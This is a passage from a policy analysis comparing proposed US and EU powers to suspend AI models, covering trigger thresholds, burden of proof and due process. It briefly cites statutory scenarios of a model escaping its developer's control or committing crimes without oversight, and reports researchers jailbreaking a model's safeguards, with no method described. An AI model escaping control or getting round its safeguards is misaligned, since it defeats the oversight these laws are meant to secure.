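Three federal proposals were also still drafts or outlines. On 19 November three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. As of September, they hadn't settled how much power the government would have (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).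 A power to block releases might not cover models already in use.

Anthropic wrote the third draft and confirmed in October that it was circulating the text. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). No department or official could order one alone.

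| Law or proposal | Trigger | Proof | Who decides | Hearing | Duration | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | No set standard | European Commission | Before, unless urgent | No set limit | Agreed safeguards or EU courts |
| EU, Article 79 | Risk to health, safety or rights, and a breach of the Act | Official evaluation | National authority | Before, unless urgent | No set limit | Correct the breach |
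| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination | Commerce Secretary | Before, unless too urgent; another afterwards on request | Up to 45 days | Meet the order's criteria |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding | Commerce Secretary | Before, if the company asked in time | 90 days, renewable | Meet the order's criteria or win in court |
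| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary's determination | Homeland Security Secretary | None; petition within 48 hours | No set limit | Petition or appeals court |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Serious and immediate danger | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | Under negotiation | Federal government | Challenge in court | Under negotiation | Win in court |
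| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat to over 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Enough to persuade a judge | Federal judge | In court | Not reported | Not reported |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | Not defined | State officials | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must occur in one of three ways. The model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing assistance that isn't publicly available. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person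 did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

The same figures appear in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a 2025 law that makes large developers assess and report on such risks but gives the state no power to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft closely tracked the frameworks in SB 53 and in similar measures from New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The figures therefore seem to have spread by copying. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 used $500 million.

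The high figures in SB 53 mainly limit which risks a company has to report on, but in a suspension law they would determine when the government can act. The words "single incident" would then exclude many deaths that happen separately. Either 737 MAX crash would have passed the test. Phenformin would have failed it because the deaths happened one at a time, even though the FDA thought the drug might be killing as many as 60 people a month. The 124 deaths linked to GM's ignition switches wouldn't have counted either. An AI model that led thousands of users to harm themselves would be outside section 8 for the same reason.

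The test also sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. Suppose that suspending a model costs $50 million a week, as in the invented example from the first section. A provisional order that ran for the full 45 days would cost about $320 million. To be worth that, it would have to prevent a $1 billion incident that was at least 32% likely to happen in those 45 days. For a $100 billion disaster, a probability of 0.32% would be enough. "Foreseeable and material" could describe either risk, so the Secretary would have to weigh the cost of suspension against the risk with little guidance from the law.

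The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which does not supply the missing probability. A risk can be present long before any harm is near. Someone who keeps dynamite in a kitchen runs a present risk of an explosion, even if the dynamite is unlikely to go off this year. Read literally, "imminent" adds very little, because nearly any catastrophic risk from a model in use is present. A court might decide that Congress must have meant more.

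The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify a period over which to assess the likelihood of harm. Judge Corcoran's test in the phenformin case was clearer because it used the time that ordinary proceedings would take.

### How the June 2026 suspension would have fared

In June 2026, the Commerce Department knew that Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. A cyberattack can do more than $1 billion in damage; the White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 attack, cost about $10 billion. But Anthropic said that weaker public models could find the same flaws, and the FRONTIER Act counts help with a cyber weapon only if it "is not publicly available".

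The government could reply that its concern is the much more dangerous help the same bypass might allow, not the flaws Amazon found. It could also cite another clause, which excludes public information from the definition only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". Under that clause, the same answers from a rival's chatbot wouldn't help Anthropic. The two clauses support different conclusions, and a court would have to reconcile them.

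The Secretary could probably have issued a provisional order against Fable 5, since that would have required only a preliminary view of the risk. A final order would have been much harder to defend without better evidence than Amazon's report. The case for suspending Mythos 5 is weaker still, because Section 8 lets the Secretary restrict particular users, so the government could have cut off only the one organisation it suspected of ties to China.

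The final order wouldn't have mattered in June, because the suspension lasted 18 days and the Secretary would have had 30 days to decide even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day. The government could have imposed much the same suspension under the FRONTIER Act without ever defending its evidence in a hearing or in court. But it would have had to tell Anthropic what to fix and send Congress the order and its preliminary basis within three days.

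The government might also have avoided section 8. The bill makes that section the only way federal officials can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter cited a different ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future Secretary could do the same, and the company would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Anthropic's draft, as The News International describes it, bars officials from suspending a model on their own and doesn't limit that bar to one ground.

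Under that draft, the department would have had to convince a judge that there was an imminent threat of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The evidence that became public would probably not have been enough. If the department had secret evidence, such as proof that a Chinese-linked group was using the jailbreak, it could have shown that to the judge in private.

### A dangerous test result and no attack

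Suppose a company has been selling access to a model for three months. A government laboratory finds that the model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, including steps that no public source explains. The safeguards block these answers but fail about once in 200 attempts. Nobody is known to have tried to make the virus.

The FRONTIER Act would probably allow an order, because the risk exists now and an epidemic could easily harm more than 50 people, but the order would fail if a court read "imminent" to mean that an attack was close. Anthropic's draft looks harder to satisfy, since a judge asked to find an imminent threat would probably want to know who was about to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't allow an order, because no incident has occurred. The EU's Article 93 fits the case best, since it lets the Commission act on its own tests and on foreseeable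 harm.

Whether an order would be sensible is a separate question. If officials put the chance of an attack in the next 45 days at 1 in 1,000, and thought it would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll would be ten deaths. At $10 million per life, that is $100 million of expected harm, well below the $320 million cost of suspending the model. But if blocking biology questions cost $2 million a week and removed 80% of the risk, it would prevent $80 million of expected harm for about $13 million over the 45 days, which would be clearly worthwhile.

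Section 8 would let the Secretary impose such a narrow restriction, but only on the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk that a complete shutdown requires. Few people would call a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe imminent. A strict reading of "imminent" would therefore rule out both measures at that level of risk, even though the narrow restriction is less disruptive.

### Are the triggers too high?

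*LessWrong*'s commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the parts of the FRONTIER Act with "actual teeth" apply only to catastrophic risks. The News International reports the same complaint about Anthropic's draft, and notes that the company would be subject to the law it is proposing. The AI Kill Switch Act sets lower thresholds, but a suspension under it could come too late, because the first incident might itself be a disaster.

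Defenders of a high trigger can answer that the FRONTIER Act requires a risk of catastrophe, not an actual one. The bill also has other tools for lesser dangers, including audits, incident reports and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. And wilfully defying an emergency order could mean up to ten years in prison, which is a good reason to reserve such orders for extreme cases. These are reasonable arguments for a high bar to shutting a model down completely, but they are much less convincing when an order would only restrict how it answers a few kinds of question.

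### Are they too vague?

The opposite worry is that officials could interpret these terms however they like. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, describes California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" as "standards of judgment, not measurements". That description could also apply to "imminent catastrophic risk". The fear of political use is plausible, because the June order came from a government already in a public fight with Anthropic.

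Aviation law's "unsafe condition" and drug law's "imminent hazard" are vague standards too. But the FAA has issued airworthiness directives for decades, so airlines have a fair idea of what "unsafe condition" means in practice, and FAA engineers can usually point to a broken part. The Commerce Secretary would start with no comparable record and would rely on tests whose reliability experts still dispute.

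To make up for this, the FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who never published methods would never have to produce an assessment. The bill also lets the Secretary overrule the department's AI security chief and choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Bureau of AI describes an updated November version of the bill that adds an Office of AI Security and wider incident reporting. Neither change would require an assessment when the Secretary has published no methods.

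Anthropic's draft deals with political misuse more directly by giving the decision to a judge. Courts can move quickly. In 1979 Judge Robinson, of the same Washington court that the draft names, ordered the DC-10 grounded the day before the FAA suspended its certificate. But a judge would know much less about AI than a specialist agency, and might be reluctant to act on a disputed test when nobody had been hurt.

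The government can already suspend models with fewer limits than legislation would impose, which gives supporters of legislation a strong reply to the charge that it is vague. LawAI, a legal research group, says that whether or not the June order was wise, it relied on improvised powers and gave "no due process for the affected company". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model. Even a vague law would be an improvement if it required written reasons, an end date and a hearing, and if officials couldn't get around it by citing export controls.

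Even with a federal law, both the federal government and a state might have the power to shut down a company's models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. That list doesn't include shutdown orders, so California might still be able to give itself the power to issue them. A company that satisfied the Commerce Secretary might then also have to satisfy a governor from the other party, under a different definition of an emergency.
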